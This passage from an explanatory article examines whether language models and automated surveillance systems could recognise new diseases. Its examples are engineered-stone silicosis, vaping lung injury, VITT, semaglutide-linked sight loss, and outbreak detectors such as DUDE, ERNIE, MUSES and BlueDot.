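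In California, though, other mistakes were more common. *Silicosis Among Immigrant Engineered Stone (Quartz) Countertop Fabrication Workers in California* (Fazio, Gandhi and colleagues, 2023) describes 52 patients, 30 of whom first received a different diagnosis. Nine were diagnosed with bacterial pneumonia, eight with tuberculosis and only two with sarcoidosis. Just one of the eight turned out to have tuberculosis. The difference may depend on whom patients see first. Almost half of the Californians went to an emergency department, where pneumonia is a much more familiar diagnosis than sarcoidosis.

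Engineered-stone silicosis is not a new disease for any current language model, because all of them have training cutoffs long after 2010. But even a model with a much earlier cutoff might have recognised it if told what the patient's work involved. BMJ Group's *Call prompted by treating first 8 cases of artificial stone silicosis* (2024), on the first British patients, quotes a lung specialist who compares them with the fork grinders of Sheffield. A local doctor had described the grinders' incurable "asthma", caused by grinding without water, in 1843. A model like Talkie, whose training text stops in 1930, could plausibly diagnose a man who "cuts slabs of crushed quartz without water", but would be much less likely to do so if he were described only as a "kitchen fitter".

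### How much the job changes the diagnosis

Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of what the job is worth. For a patient who has either silicosis or sarcoidosis, the odds are:

P(silicosis | job, scan) ÷ P(sarcoidosis | job, scan) = [ P(silicosis | job) ÷ P(sarcoidosis | job) ] × [ P(scan | silicosis) ÷ P(scan | sarcoidosis) ]

If the scan looks the same in both diseases, the last bracket is about 1 and the scan doesn't help to distinguish them. The diagnosis then depends almost entirely on the patient's job. When Queensland offered screening to all its current and former worktop cutters, more than 25% received a diagnosis of silicosis. Suppose that 1 person in 2,000 has sarcoidosis, whatever their job. For a worktop cutter, the odds are 0.25 to 0.0005, or 500 to 1 in favour of silicosis. If 1 person in 20,000 in the general population has silicosis, the odds for a patient whose job nobody recorded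 are 10 to 1 in favour of sarcoidosis.

The two population figures are only illustrative, and real cases are less clear-cut. *Silicosis, Sarcoidosis, and Silicosarcoidosis Are Overlapping Diagnoses and Difficult to Differentiate* describes 12 workers who had breathed in silica. Doctors diagnosed three with silicosis, five with sarcoidosis and four with both. The workers were seen at a specialist centre, which gets the most doubtful cases. Silica may also contribute to sarcoidosis, so a model shouldn't answer "silicosis" for everyone who has cut stone. It should also list tuberculosis as a possibility, because silica makes it more likely.

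No published study seems to have tested directly whether adding an occupation to a patient's notes changes a language model's diagnosis. Researchers could easily test this by giving a model the same description and scan report each time and changing only the job, from none stated to office worker to worktop cutter.

### Records that leave out the job

A model that reads medical records will often find no mention of the patient's job. *Text mining occupations from the mental health electronic health record* searched the records of 341,720 patients in south London, including the free text, and found no occupation for 43.3% of them and for about half of those aged 16 to 29. *Characterizing employment of colorectal cancer survivors using electronic health records* could establish employment status and industry for only about half of a group of US patients, even with insurance data.

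The same gap affects patients already diagnosed with silicosis. *Surveillance of Silicosis Using Electronic Case Reporting* (Flattery, Woolsey and colleagues, 2023) examined 41 patients whose electronic records listed the disease. Sixteen probably had it, but their records lacked the facts needed to confirm it, such as an occupation, a scan or a biopsy.

Missing job records limit how much a more knowledgeable model would help. Suppose 57% of records state the patient's job, as in south London, and a model recognises silicosis in 90% of patients whose job is recorded and 5% of the rest. It would find about 53% of cases. If it recognised every case where the job was recorded, it would still find only 59%. If instead it asked every patient about their work and got no better at diagnosis, it would find 90%. Chest clinics may record jobs more carefully than psychiatric services do, but asking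 about work would still help more than a small gain in medical knowledge.

### Whether models ask about work

Nobody seems to have measured how often language models ask patients about their work without being told to. The closest evidence comes from *AIPatient Arena* (Niu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), in which 12 models played the doctor with simulated patients. The main set of patients came from the hospital records of 437 real people. Each model asked one question at a time, up to a limit, and then gave a diagnosis and a treatment plan. Another AI system counted the models' failures, and clinicians checked the scoring.

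The models were polite and clear but, depending on the model, failed to ask about past illnesses in 62% to 95% of consultations. GPT-5.5, which had the best overall score and almost full marks for the quality of its questions, did not ask in 93%. When a patient gave a vague answer, each of the 12 models failed to follow it up about 90% of the time or more. This could be a serious weakness in identifying exposures, because a patient may well describe twenty years of cutting stone as "a bit of building work".

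Niu and colleagues don't report a separate figure for occupation. A model that doesn't ask about past illnesses probably doesn't ask about past jobs either, but the limit on questions may have forced it to choose between topics, and a patient in a real clinic can answer more questions. In 190 consultations where the models had gathered enough information, their diagnosis scores were 0.15 to 0.28 points higher, on a five-point scale, than across all consultations. This suggests that better questions would improve diagnosis, although patients who are easy to interview may also be easy to diagnose. The patients came from an intensive care database that is more than a decade old, so every model's training data almost certainly covered their illnesses.

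The design of an AI doctor can also steer it away from asking about a patient's work. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), the instructions for the doctor's role mention medications, allergies, smoking, alcohol, drug use and sexual activity, among other things, but not the patient's job. The simulated patients in *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) do have an occupation, which a model can learn by asking for the social history.

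*DocCHA* (2025) takes a riskier approach. Its model first infers the most likely diagnosis from the symptoms, then asks about the history typically relevant to it, such as travel, contacts or medication. For a worktop cutter, the first guess might be tuberculosis. The model would then ask where the patient had lived, and many of these workers come from countries where tuberculosis is common. In *Silicosis Among Engineered Stone Workers in Ontario, Canada*, Abdelsayad, Lau and Tarlo (2026) suspect that doctors make this mistake. Most of their 20 patients were immigrants from Southeast Asia, and half of the 20 waited more than 13.5 months from first symptoms for the right diagnosis. A model that bases its questions on its first guess may collect accurate answers that make it more confident in the wrong disease.

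Simple instructions might fix much of this. California's health department suggests that doctors ask, "Have you done work cutting or finishing countertops". Feary and colleagues add questions about earlier jobs, visible dust and whether workmates have fallen ill. They recommend allowing an hour for a new patient at a specialist clinic, but few general doctors have that much time. A chatbot could spend an hour questioning every patient, so a model might do this part of diagnosis better than a busy doctor, even without new medical knowledge.

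Once a model has a worker's job title, it still has to infer the exposure. Epidemiologists do this with a job-exposure matrix, a table that estimates how likely people in each occupation are to be exposed to a harmful substance, and at what level. *Automatic Occupational Coding through Retrieval-Augmented Generation* covers the earlier step of turning a worker's own description of a job into a standard code. But if a workshop switches from granite to engineered stone, its workers breathe in far more silica under the same job titles, so the matrix goes out of date, as a model does.

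Other studies of language models in occupational medicine start from questions already known to involve work. *Comparison of ChatGPT and Internet Research for Clinical Research and Decision-Making* is a randomised trial of ChatGPT as a research aid for questions in the specialty, and Vella, Senia and colleagues (2026), in *Application of large language models as decision support tools*, applied models to occupational health decisions about industrial workers. Such studies can show whether a model helps an occupational physician, but not whether it would suggest a work-related cause for a patient who reports only a cough.

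### Vaping in 2019

The harmful substance in silicosis was well known, but in the summer of 2019 doctors in Wisconsin and Illinois faced a new one. Young, previously healthy people were arriving at hospital with severe lung damage, and they had all vaped. By February 2020, CDC had counted 2,807 patients who had needed hospital treatment or died, including 68 deaths. Its case definition required vaping in the previous 90 days, abnormal shadows on a scan, and no infection or other likely explanation. The first definition of AIDS also depended partly on ruling out other causes.

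Researchers then found vitamin E acetate, an oily additive in some cannabis vapes, in lung fluid from 48 of 51 patients and from none of the healthy people they tested for comparison.

A model with a cutoff in early 2019 would have been trained on descriptions of lung damage from inhaled oil, which doctors had known about for decades, and perhaps on a few isolated reports involving e-cigarettes. If a patient's notes mentioned vaping, it could reasonably have suggested an inhalation injury and told the patient to stop vaping. It could not have identified vitamin E acetate without the laboratory results. If its questions covered only smoking, as in many standard histories, a patient who vaped could truthfully have answered no.

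### Blood clots after a COVID-19 vaccine

In early 2021, doctors in several European countries saw an illness in people who had recently received AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. The patients had blood clots, often in the veins of the brain or abdomen, but very few platelets, the cell fragments that help blood to clot. A shortage of platelets usually causes bleeding. The illness is now called vaccine-induced immune thrombotic thrombocytopenia, or VITT. Dabbiru, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombocytopenia and Thrombosis (VITT)*, put its frequency at about 1 in 100,000 vaccinated people.

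Doctors already knew one illness with the same odd combination. Heparin, a drug that prevents clots, occasionally causes them because the patient's immune system makes antibodies against heparin bound to a protein called platelet factor 4 (PF4). These antibodies activate the platelets, which are used up as they form clots. *Vaccine-Induced Immune Thrombotic Thrombocytopenia (VITT)-like Syndrome* traces this reaction back more than 60 years. Researchers identified the antibodies in 1992, and in the past two decades doctors recognised unusual forms, some of which began only after the patient had stopped taking heparin. Rare "spontaneous" cases also occurred in people who had never been given the drug.

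*New perspectives on the induction and acceleration of immune-associated thrombosis* points out that the new patients had not received heparin before they fell ill. They still tested strongly positive for antibodies to PF4. *To what extent AstraZeneca ChAdOx1 nCoV-19 vaccine is safe and effective?* summarises an early report by Schultz and colleagues on five patients who fell ill 7 to 10 days after their first dose. They were among more than 130,000 vaccinated people, and five cases of such a rare illness were far too many to be a coincidence. Schultz and colleagues concluded that this was a rare, vaccine-related variant of the spontaneous heparin reaction.

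They reached this conclusion by analogy with the heparin reaction. The findings matched, the delay was about right for an immune response, and a laboratory test confirmed the resemblance. A model with a training cutoff at the end of 2020 could have followed some of these steps.

| Step | Relevant text before 2021 | What a model could do |
|---|---|---|
| Link clots and low platelets to the heparin reaction | Decades of articles | Probably suggest it |
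| Explain the lack of heparin | A small literature on spontaneous cases | Perhaps recall it |
| Test for antibodies to PF4 | The standard test for the heparin reaction | Recommend the test, but not know the result |
| Suspect the vaccine | No established link | Infer it from the timing, if the notes mention the vaccination |
| Confirm that the antibodies activate platelets | Methods designed for the heparin reaction | Perhaps recommend a method that misses many cases |
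| Give the name and frequency | None | Neither |

This is probably the best historical example in support of the view that clinical reasoning carries over to new diseases. The first and third steps needed only old knowledge, and they would have led a doctor to the right blood test. They would also have given the doctor reason to be cautious with heparin, a common treatment for a clot in the brain. Doctors in 2021 avoided it in these patients in case it made the reaction worse.

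The fifth step shows how the same analogy could mislead. According to *Anti-PF4 VITT antibodies are oligoclonal and variably inhibited by heparin*, many of the antibodies do not activate platelets treated with heparin, and laboratories need to add PF4 to detect them reliably. A model relying on older articles might have recommended the usual test with heparin, then taken a negative result as evidence against the diagnosis. A false negative could have been fatal, since 22% of patients died in the largest study available when that paper appeared.

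Every current model was trained on text about VITT. No one appears to have given these cases to a model trained only on text from before 2021, although this could be done with the small finance models that have yearly cutoffs.

### Semaglutide and sudden loss of sight

A more recent example is a drug reaction that regulators recognised in 2025. Semaglutide, the diabetes and weight-loss drug in Ozempic and Wegovy, appears to raise the risk of NAION, a condition in which the optic nerve loses part of its blood supply and the patient suddenly loses some sight in one eye. In July 2024, Hathaway and colleagues reported in JAMA Ophthalmology on patients at a specialist eye clinic in Boston. Among those with type 2 diabetes, 17 of the 194 who took semaglutide developed NAION, compared with 6 of the 516 who took other diabetes drugs. After adjusting for other differences between the groups, the risk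 was about four times as high with semaglutide.

People referred to such a clinic already have eye or nerve problems, so these rates don't apply to everyone who takes the drug. Larger studies found a smaller effect. In June 2025, the European Medicines Agency concluded that semaglutide roughly doubles the risk and that NAION may affect up to 1 in 10,000 users.

A model trained before July 2024 would have had an obvious alternative explanation, because diabetes itself increases the risk of NAION. It could have blamed the diabetes and sounded entirely sensible. Even a fully informed doctor can't be sure about one patient. If a drug multiplies a risk by R, the share of cases among its users that would not have happened without it is about:

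(R − 1) ÷ R

With R at 2, semaglutide accounts for half of the cases among its users, but doctors cannot tell which half from individual patients' notes, so they needed to compare large groups of patients. VITT has a distinctive antibody, so clever reasoning about one patient could have uncovered it.

### Judging whether a drug caused a reaction

Drug regulators collect reports of suspected side effects and judge how likely it is that the drug caused them. A common scale, from WHO and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden, runs from "certain" to "unlikely", with two other categories for reports that lack information. Assessors consider whether the timing fits, whether another illness or drug could explain the reaction, and whether it improved when the patient stopped taking the drug. The scale gives little weight to whether the reaction has been reported before, since one of its purposes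 is to help find new ones. A model could therefore apply it sensibly to a reaction missing from its training text.

Researchers have begun to test models on this task. *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality* (Ha, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared models, including versions of GPT and Gemini, on reports submitted to the US drug regulator. *Biomedical Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering for Causality Assessment* (Heckmann, Papoutsi and colleagues, 2026) examined models specialised in biomedical text. Agreement with human assessors would be useful evidence that a model can follow the criteria. But most reports to regulators concern drugs and reactions that have been in the literature for years, so a model could often guess the right category because its training data already linked the drug to the reaction.

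Models do well at the easier task of identifying the illness. Larghero, Schneeweiss and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying interstitial lung disease with large language models*, studied lung inflammation and scarring, a known and sometimes fatal side effect of certain cancer drugs. They took 309 cancer patients whose records contained a code for the disease, and two lung specialists decided which of them had it. Twelve open models read the insurance claims, the doctors' notes or both, and the researchers compared them with 20 published rules that use claims alone. Across the 36 combinations of model and input, the share of flagged patients who had the disease was 14.3 percentage points higher than with the best rule that didn't depend on codes from specialists.

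More accurate flags make drug reactions easier to find, because wrongly flagged patients dilute the evidence. Suppose a drug doubles the risk of a disease, but 40% of the flagged patients who don't take the drug are wrongly flagged. If people who take the drug are wrongly flagged at the same rate as people who don't, the drug will appear to multiply the risk by only 1.6 (0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1). However, the models in this study only had to recognise a disease they had read about, not work out that a drug had caused it.

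There seems to be no published test of a language model on an illness caused by work or medical treatment and first described after the model's training cutoff. Semaglutide would be a good first test. GPT-4o's training text ends in late 2023, before the Boston study, so it would not cover the drug's link to sudden loss of sight. Researchers could describe patients with sudden loss of sight, list several drugs with their starting dates, and ask which might be responsible. They would also need to include patients on other drugs, because a model that always blamed the newest prescription would do well on the semaglutide cases and be wrong about most of the others.

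## Detecting a new disease across many patients

Doctors have found many new diseases by looking at groups of patients. The first report of AIDS described five men. According to *EPIMIC*, a paper on a French surveillance program, an unexplained rise in deaths in Philadelphia in 1976 led to the discovery of the bacterium that causes Legionnaires' disease. Doctors also had to compare hundreds of patients to link semaglutide to sudden loss of sight.

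Doctors also detected COVID-19 through a group of patients. Li, Cui and Zhang (2020), in *Who Was the First Doctor to Report the COVID-19 Outbreak in Wuhan*, describe how Zhang Jixian, the doctor who noticed the odd CT scans, saw a couple with fever and cough on 26 December 2019 and insisted on scanning their son as well. According to *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses*, his scan was abnormal too, and the next day the hospital reported four such scans, including one from another patient, to the local health authorities.

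Some people conclude that asking a model about one patient at a time is the wrong approach. Doctors can also miss a pattern when each sees only a few of the patients. *ICARES*, a paper on a Dutch detection tool, describes a 1999 outbreak of Legionnaires' disease in the Netherlands. Doctors noticed it 14 days after the first patient went into hospital, when another 70 patients were already in hospitals around the country. Those doctors knew the disease, but each hospital may have had too few cases to suspect an outbreak.

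### Five patients instead of one

In the earlier example of Bayes' rule, one patient with findings 5 times as likely under the catch-all had about a 0.5% chance of having an undescribed disease. Now suppose that five patients have such findings, and that either one undescribed disease explains all five or known diseases do. If the prior odds stay at 1 to 1,000, then:

odds = (1 ÷ 1,000) × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 3.125

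That is a probability of 3.125 ÷ 4.125, or about 76%. It would be 2.4% after two patients, 11% after three and 38% after four, rising with each patient even though no single patient's findings are more unusual than before.

The multiplication assumes that the cases are independent given the cause, meaning that once we know which disease the patients have, one patient's findings don't help to predict another's. This assumption often fails. Five residents of a care home may all have influenza that looks odd because they are all over 85. A faulty batch of tests could make five ordinary infections look unexplained. In either situation, the first such patient makes the others less surprising. If each of the other four multiplied the odds of a new disease by only 1.5, the odds would be 5 × 1.5⁴ to 1,000, or a probability of about 2.5%. If they added nothing, the probability would stay at 0.5%.

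It also matters how the five patients were chosen. Suppose the findings occur in 5% of patients with the new disease and 1% of patients with known diseases. In a hospital with 10,000 patients, about 100 would have these findings even if nobody had the new disease. Picking any five of them would still give a 76% probability of a new disease. The evidence for a new disease is the number of such patients above the usual number, so a detection system needs a good record of how many appear in normal months.

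### An unmodelled disease in Salt Lake County

Aronis, Ferraro and colleagues (2020), in *A Bayesian approach for detecting a disease that is not being modeled*, turned this reasoning into a program called DUDE. It uses emergency department reports on patients with influenza-like illness who have tested negative for four common viruses. Other software extracts 65 findings from each report, such as wheezing or a sore throat. DUDE learns how often each finding occurred in a baseline period and compares this with the latest 28 days:

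Bayes factor = P(recent counts | some patients have an unmodelled disease) ÷ P(recent counts | none do)

Nobody knows how often an undescribed disease causes wheezing. DUDE therefore treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely and averages over them. It does the same for the number of patients who have the disease.

Aronis and colleagues explicitly assume that each patient's findings depend only on that patient's disease, and that the findings are independent of one another within a patient. The second assumption is clearly wrong. Wheezing and laboured breathing usually occur together, so DUDE partly counts the same evidence twice.

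Aronis and colleagues tested DUDE on a 2014 outbreak of enterovirus D68, a known virus that the program did not model. The Bayes factor passed 1 on 14 September and then rose steeply. They take a value above 1 to mean that an unmodelled disease is more likely than not, which holds only if the prior odds are even. At prior odds of 1 to 1,000, the factor would have to exceed 1,000.

Officials at a children's hospital in Salt Lake City suspected enterovirus D68 by 8 September, and CDC confirmed it in Utah by 23 September. DUDE would have detected the virus about a week after the officials suspected it and about a week before CDC confirmed it. The officials may have been alerted by earlier reports, because hospitals in Missouri and Illinois had told CDC about severe cases in August. Another version of DUDE, which looked only at the 30% most unusual patients, was faster at detecting outbreaks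 of familiar viruses that the researchers treated as unknown, but it missed enterovirus D68.

### ERNIE and the Dutch family doctors

DUDE can use only the findings on its list, which did not include paralysis, a rare complication of enterovirus D68. A program that reads the doctor's own words could use anything the doctor wrote down. *AI-driven early infectious disease detection in Dutch primary care using BERT* (Homburg, Danoe and colleagues, 2025) describes such a program, ERNIE, built from 446,354 consultations with family doctors in the northern Netherlands between 2015 and 2023.

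ERNIE starts with BERTje, a Dutch version of the language model BERT, which turns each consultation note into a list of numbers (a vector), much as the embedding models used for search do. ERNIE adds the patient's age group, the month and the code the doctor gave the complaint. A second neural network, called an autoencoder, compresses all this into fewer numbers and tries to rebuild the original from them. Because it has practised on ordinary consultations, it rebuilds those well and unusual ones badly. If x₁ to xₙ are the original numbers and y₁ to yₙ the rebuilt ones, the error is:

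error = [ (x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)² ] ÷ n

ERNIE flags a consultation if its error is higher than that of 90% of the consultations in the training data. Another program looks for groups of at least five flagged consultations with similar text and patients of similar ages, and leaves out the rest. Finally, ERNIE lists the words that are common in each group but rare elsewhere. No one tells it what a particular disease looks like. The method still relies partly on diagnostic codes, because the researchers included only consultations with one of 102 codes relevant to infections, so they would have missed a new disease that doctors recorded under other codes.

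To test ERNIE on a disease new to it, a family doctor on the research team wrote 30 fictional consultations describing mosquito-borne West Nile virus. The team added them to the real notes from February 2020. ERNIE flagged 29 of the 30, a recall of 97%. It put 27 of them in one cluster with six real consultations, so the cluster had a recall of 90% (27 of 30) and a precision of 82% (27 of 33).

These are the study's only recall and precision figures, and the test was probably easier than detecting a real outbreak. One of the cluster's keywords was "mosquitoes", which would be unusual for a Dutch patient to mention in February. One person also wrote all 30 notes, so they may have resembled one another in style as well as in symptoms. In a real outbreak, the notes would come from many doctors with different habits.

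### How early ERNIE would have noticed COVID-19

Homburg and colleagues also ran ERNIE on the real consultations from January and February 2020. The Netherlands confirmed its first COVID-19 case on 27 February. ERNIE found a cluster of eight consultations with the keywords "metallic flavour", "cough", "headache" and "infection". Doctors later learned that COVID-19 can alter taste. ERNIE had no description of the disease, and BERTje, which dates from 2019, had not been trained on any text about COVID-19.

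But this was one of 32 clusters that ERNIE found in those two months. Homburg and colleagues say they already knew which outbreaks had occurred when they chose which clusters to illustrate. An official looking at the 32 keyword lists in February 2020 would have had no reason to single out the one that included metallic taste.

Nobody tested those eight patients for COVID-19, so we don't know whether they had it. *COVID 19*, a review for food virologists, reports that sewage from seven Dutch cities and Schiphol airport had no detectable virus on 6 February. *Wastewater Based Epidemiology Perspective as a Faster Protocol for Detecting Coronavirus RNA* dates the first Dutch detection to between 17 and 24 February. Sewage tests can miss a handful of infections, so a few patients in the north could have had COVID-19 in February.

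In March, ERNIE found a cluster of 498 consultations, but by then the doctors had recognised the disease and were writing its name in their notes, so "corona" was among the keywords.

To check for false alarms, the researchers ran ERNIE on data from July 2022, when no outbreaks had been reported in the region, and it found no clusters. That month is a slightly awkward choice because mpox peaked in the Netherlands at the beginning of it, according to *Factors potentially contributing to the decline of the mpox outbreak*. However, *Mpox outbreak among men who have sex with men* reports that more than half of the Dutch cases were in Amsterdam, so ERNIE's northern practices may have seen hardly any.

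A quiet July is also weak evidence about winter, when many ordinary infections circulate. A better comparison would be January and February of 2018 or 2019. The 32 clusters in early 2020 would by themselves have been a sign that something had changed if ERNIE found only two or three in those earlier months, but not if it found about 30. Homburg and colleagues have the data for this comparison but don't report it.

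The retrospective design's one real strength is that ERNIE trained only on consultations from before each test period. ERNIE also worked on data from two other Dutch regions during an unusual summer wave of RSV, a respiratory virus, in 2021. The results are therefore fair evidence that it can group unusual consultations. They don't show that it would have given an early warning, because that depends on someone choosing the right cluster without knowing what happened next.

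### Emerging topics in New York

*Presyndromic surveillance for improved detection of emerging public health threats* (Nobles, Lall and colleagues, 2022) dealt with the problem of hindsight better. Its system, MUSES, reads chief complaints, the few words a nurse records when someone arrives at an emergency department. Health departments normally sort these into fixed categories such as "respiratory" and watch the totals, so cases of a new illness may be lost in a large category or split between several.

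MUSES uses a topic model rather than fixed categories. A topic model is a statistical method that finds words that tend to occur together, such as "vomiting", "nausea" and "diarrhea". MUSES first learns 25 topics from past visits. It then learns 25 more from the latest visits, making them as different as possible from the old ones. For each new topic, it searches for an unexpected number of patients within one to three hours, at one hospital or all of them, and among particular ages or one sex.

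The researchers ran MUSES on more than 28 million visits to 53 New York hospitals between 2010 and 2016. Staff at the city's health department then rated the 500 highest-scoring clusters from MUSES, mixed with 500 from another method, without knowing which method had produced each cluster. They judged 320 of the MUSES clusters (64%) to be meaningful, compared with 246 (49%) from the other method. Among each method's top 200, 26 MUSES clusters and 17 from the other method were highly relevant to public health.

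Nobles and colleagues compared MUSES with a program that looks for unusual keywords, not with the city's standard surveillance. Their study therefore doesn't show that MUSES finds outbreaks sooner than a health department already would. They recommend using it alongside standard methods, which they expect to be better for familiar diseases.

Most of the meaningful clusters were also events such as car accidents. When staff could mark topics to ignore or to watch, the number of clusters resembling ones they had rejected fell from 78 to 3 over nine months of data, and the number of highly relevant clusters rose from 32 to 49. The highly relevant clusters included exposure to carbon monoxide and meningitis, but none was a new disease.

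MUSES's results for COVID-19 are less encouraging. New York confirmed its first case on 1 March 2020, but the earliest of the 33 top-scoring clusters that Nobles and colleagues list is from 17 March. It consisted of 42 people with smoke inhalation or a cough, some of whom probably had COVID-19. Another 29 clusters, all probably COVID-19, date from 18 March to 5 April, when the epidemic was already obvious. Martinez, Rozova and colleagues (2026), in *Recent Progress in the Application of Natural Language Processing*, nevertheless write that MUSES identified COVID-19 clusters "at early stages". Smaller clusters may have appeared earlier with lower scores. Nobles and colleagues had expected difficulty because fever and cough fit the old topics well.

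Their way of rating clusters would be useful for testing ERNIE. Researchers could run ERNIE on every month from 2015 to 2023, remove the dates and any mention of "corona", and ask epidemiologists which clusters they would investigate. If the epidemiologists picked the eight patients with the metallic taste, that would be much better evidence of early detection.

### What BlueDot detected

The best-known claim that AI detected a new disease early concerns BlueDot, a Canadian company. According to MIT Technology Review's *AI could help with the next pandemic* (2020), BlueDot alerted its clients to unusual pneumonia in Wuhan on 30 December 2019, nine days before WHO. BlueDot gives the date as 31 December. Its page for developers also gives the lead over WHO as nine days, but its history, *Those who cannot remember the past are condemned to repeat it*, gives five.

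The two figures seem to be measured to different events. WHO published its first outbreak report on 5 January and reported a new coronavirus on 9 January. BlueDot warned its clients before WHO published anything, but according to WHO, its staff picked up the Wuhan notice on 31 December, the same day as BlueDot's alert, and asked China for more information the next day.

BlueDot's software did not examine patients itself but found a report that doctors had recognised something new. It reads news and official statements, in 65 languages according to CBS News' *The computer algorithm that was among the first to detect the coronavirus*. AIwire's *Detecting Coronavirus* (2020) reports that the signals the software spotted included references to "undiagnosed pneumonia" in Wuhan, which BlueDot's experts then reviewed. Zhang had noticed the odd scans on 26 December. On 30 December, the city's health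 commission sent urgent notices to hospitals, and the notices leaked online, according to the Congressional Research Service's *COVID-19 and China*.

Other services found the outbreak at about the same time. AP's *Can AI flag disease outbreaks faster than humans?* credits the first public alert outside China to HealthMap, an automated system at Boston Children's Hospital, which issued it late on the evening of 30 December, Boston time. HealthMap rated the seriousness 3 out of 5. ProMED, a network of volunteers, sent a more detailed report about half an hour later. Its deputy editor had started working on that report four hours before HealthMap's alert, after a contact emailed her a post from a Chinese forum.

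Reading the news quickly is still useful. BlueDot's founder and a Toronto doctor used flight data to find which cities had the most travellers from Wuhan, and cases soon appeared in several of them. But software that reads the news can shorten only the time between the first written report and the rest of the world reading it. *Early Surveillance and Public Health Emergency Responses* estimates that about 20 days passed between the first known patient's illness and the hospital's report. A system like ERNIE is meant to shorten that earlier period, which is harder.

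### False alarms and privacy

A system that checks many places every day will often find something odd by chance. *A Bayesian System to Detect and Track Outbreaks of Influenza-Like Illnesses* describes a newer relative of DUDE. This newer system monitors how well the known diseases explain each day's patients and checks for a fall. According to Martinez and colleagues, it marks a day as unusual if chance would produce a result like that day's less than 1% of the time. With 100 counties, it would wrongly mark about one county as unusual each day, so the program looks for several unusual days in a row.

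*Implementation and Initial Analysis of a Laboratory-Based Weekly Biosurveillance System* provides a rare count of alarms from everyday use. The French system it describes raised 34 alarms in under three years, and 14 of them (41%) led the health authority to issue an alert. That is a manageable number, but the system counts known bacteria that laboratories have already identified. Alarms based on symptoms alone would probably be wrong more often. Aronis and colleagues consider some false alarms inevitable, because a threshold high enough to prevent them would also delay real alarms.

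The smallest clusters are the hardest to keep private. ERNIE's summaries include the patients' ages, sex and postcode areas. Neighbours might recognise eight people with a metallic taste in one small town, even without their names. *Infectious Disease Surveillance in the Era of Big Data and AI* (Idahor, Esomu and colleagues, 2025) warns that people can sometimes identify patients in anonymised records by linking them to other data. A health department could hide any group below a certain size, but it would then lose the earliest warnings, because every cluster is small in the first weeks of a new disease.

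### Chatbots that see many patients

A chatbot used by millions of people receives more descriptions of symptoms than any hospital. According to Medical Economics' *The perfect storm* (2026), OpenAI found that 5% of all messages to ChatGPT over a year were about health. But a chatbot doesn't normally compare different users' conversations, so if five people in a city describe the same odd illness on the same day, it answers each of them individually. To detect such clusters, someone would have to build a separate system that searches across conversations.

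Language models can do much of the work needed to detect a new disease across many patients. In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) used them to extract symptoms from the admission notes of 104,248 patients with possible infections. The models were about as accurate as doctors, and a clustering program then sorted the patients into seven groups that differed in the source of infection and the risk of death. *Chatbot Health Use Reveals Personal and Practical Needs* describes how researchers grouped more than 500,000 health conversations with Microsoft's Copilot from January 2026 by topic to learn what people ask about.

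No one appears to have published a test of whether chatbot conversations reveal an outbreak. *LLMs in Public Health*, a survey, counts 53 studies of language models in disease surveillance. It lists news, social media and medical records as the studies' main sources, and mentions chatbot conversations only under the heading of public health interventions.

The closest thing to a real case from 2026 is much more modest, and it involved a known disease. *Did ChatGPT help health officials solve a weird outbreak?* (2026) describes a Salmonella outbreak linked to a county fair in Illinois in August 2024, which officials reported in CDC's weekly bulletin in February 2026. The county sheriff first noticed the cluster, without any software, when many potential jurors said they had a stomach bug. Officials identified 13 cases and consulted a chatbot about the outbreak, but it's unclear whether this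 helped.

Conversations would also be flawed data. One worried person may ask the same question ten times, and news of an outbreak makes healthy people ask about its symptoms. Google's Flu Trends, which estimated influenza from searches, drew criticism for overestimating it and closed in 2015, according to AP. Companies may also be unwilling to search private conversations. According to Becker's *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Health*, OpenAI has said that it encrypts conversations in ChatGPT Health, keeps them apart from other chats and does not train its main models on them. Users who have read that promise may not expect anyone to look for clusters of illness in their conversations, even with names removed.

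If people agreed to it, though, pooling could make use of a model that is unreliable on single patients. The model in the earlier example wrongly flags 5% of patients with known diseases. If 1,000 such patients in a region consulted it each week, it would flag about 50, usually within 7 either way. If 20 people with a new disease also consulted it and it flagged them all, the total would be about 70, which would rarely happen by chance. Five such people would not stand out in the total, so to detect a group that small, the system would also have to check whether the flagged patients resembled one another.

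Detecting a new disease across many patients works best when the disease arrives suddenly. MUSES looks for patients who arrive within a few hours of one another, and DUDE compares one month with those before it. VEXAS patients saw different specialists over many years, so neither system would have had a sudden rise to detect. Beck and colleagues found VEXAS in a large group through a shared mutation, which no doctor had recorded in the notes.
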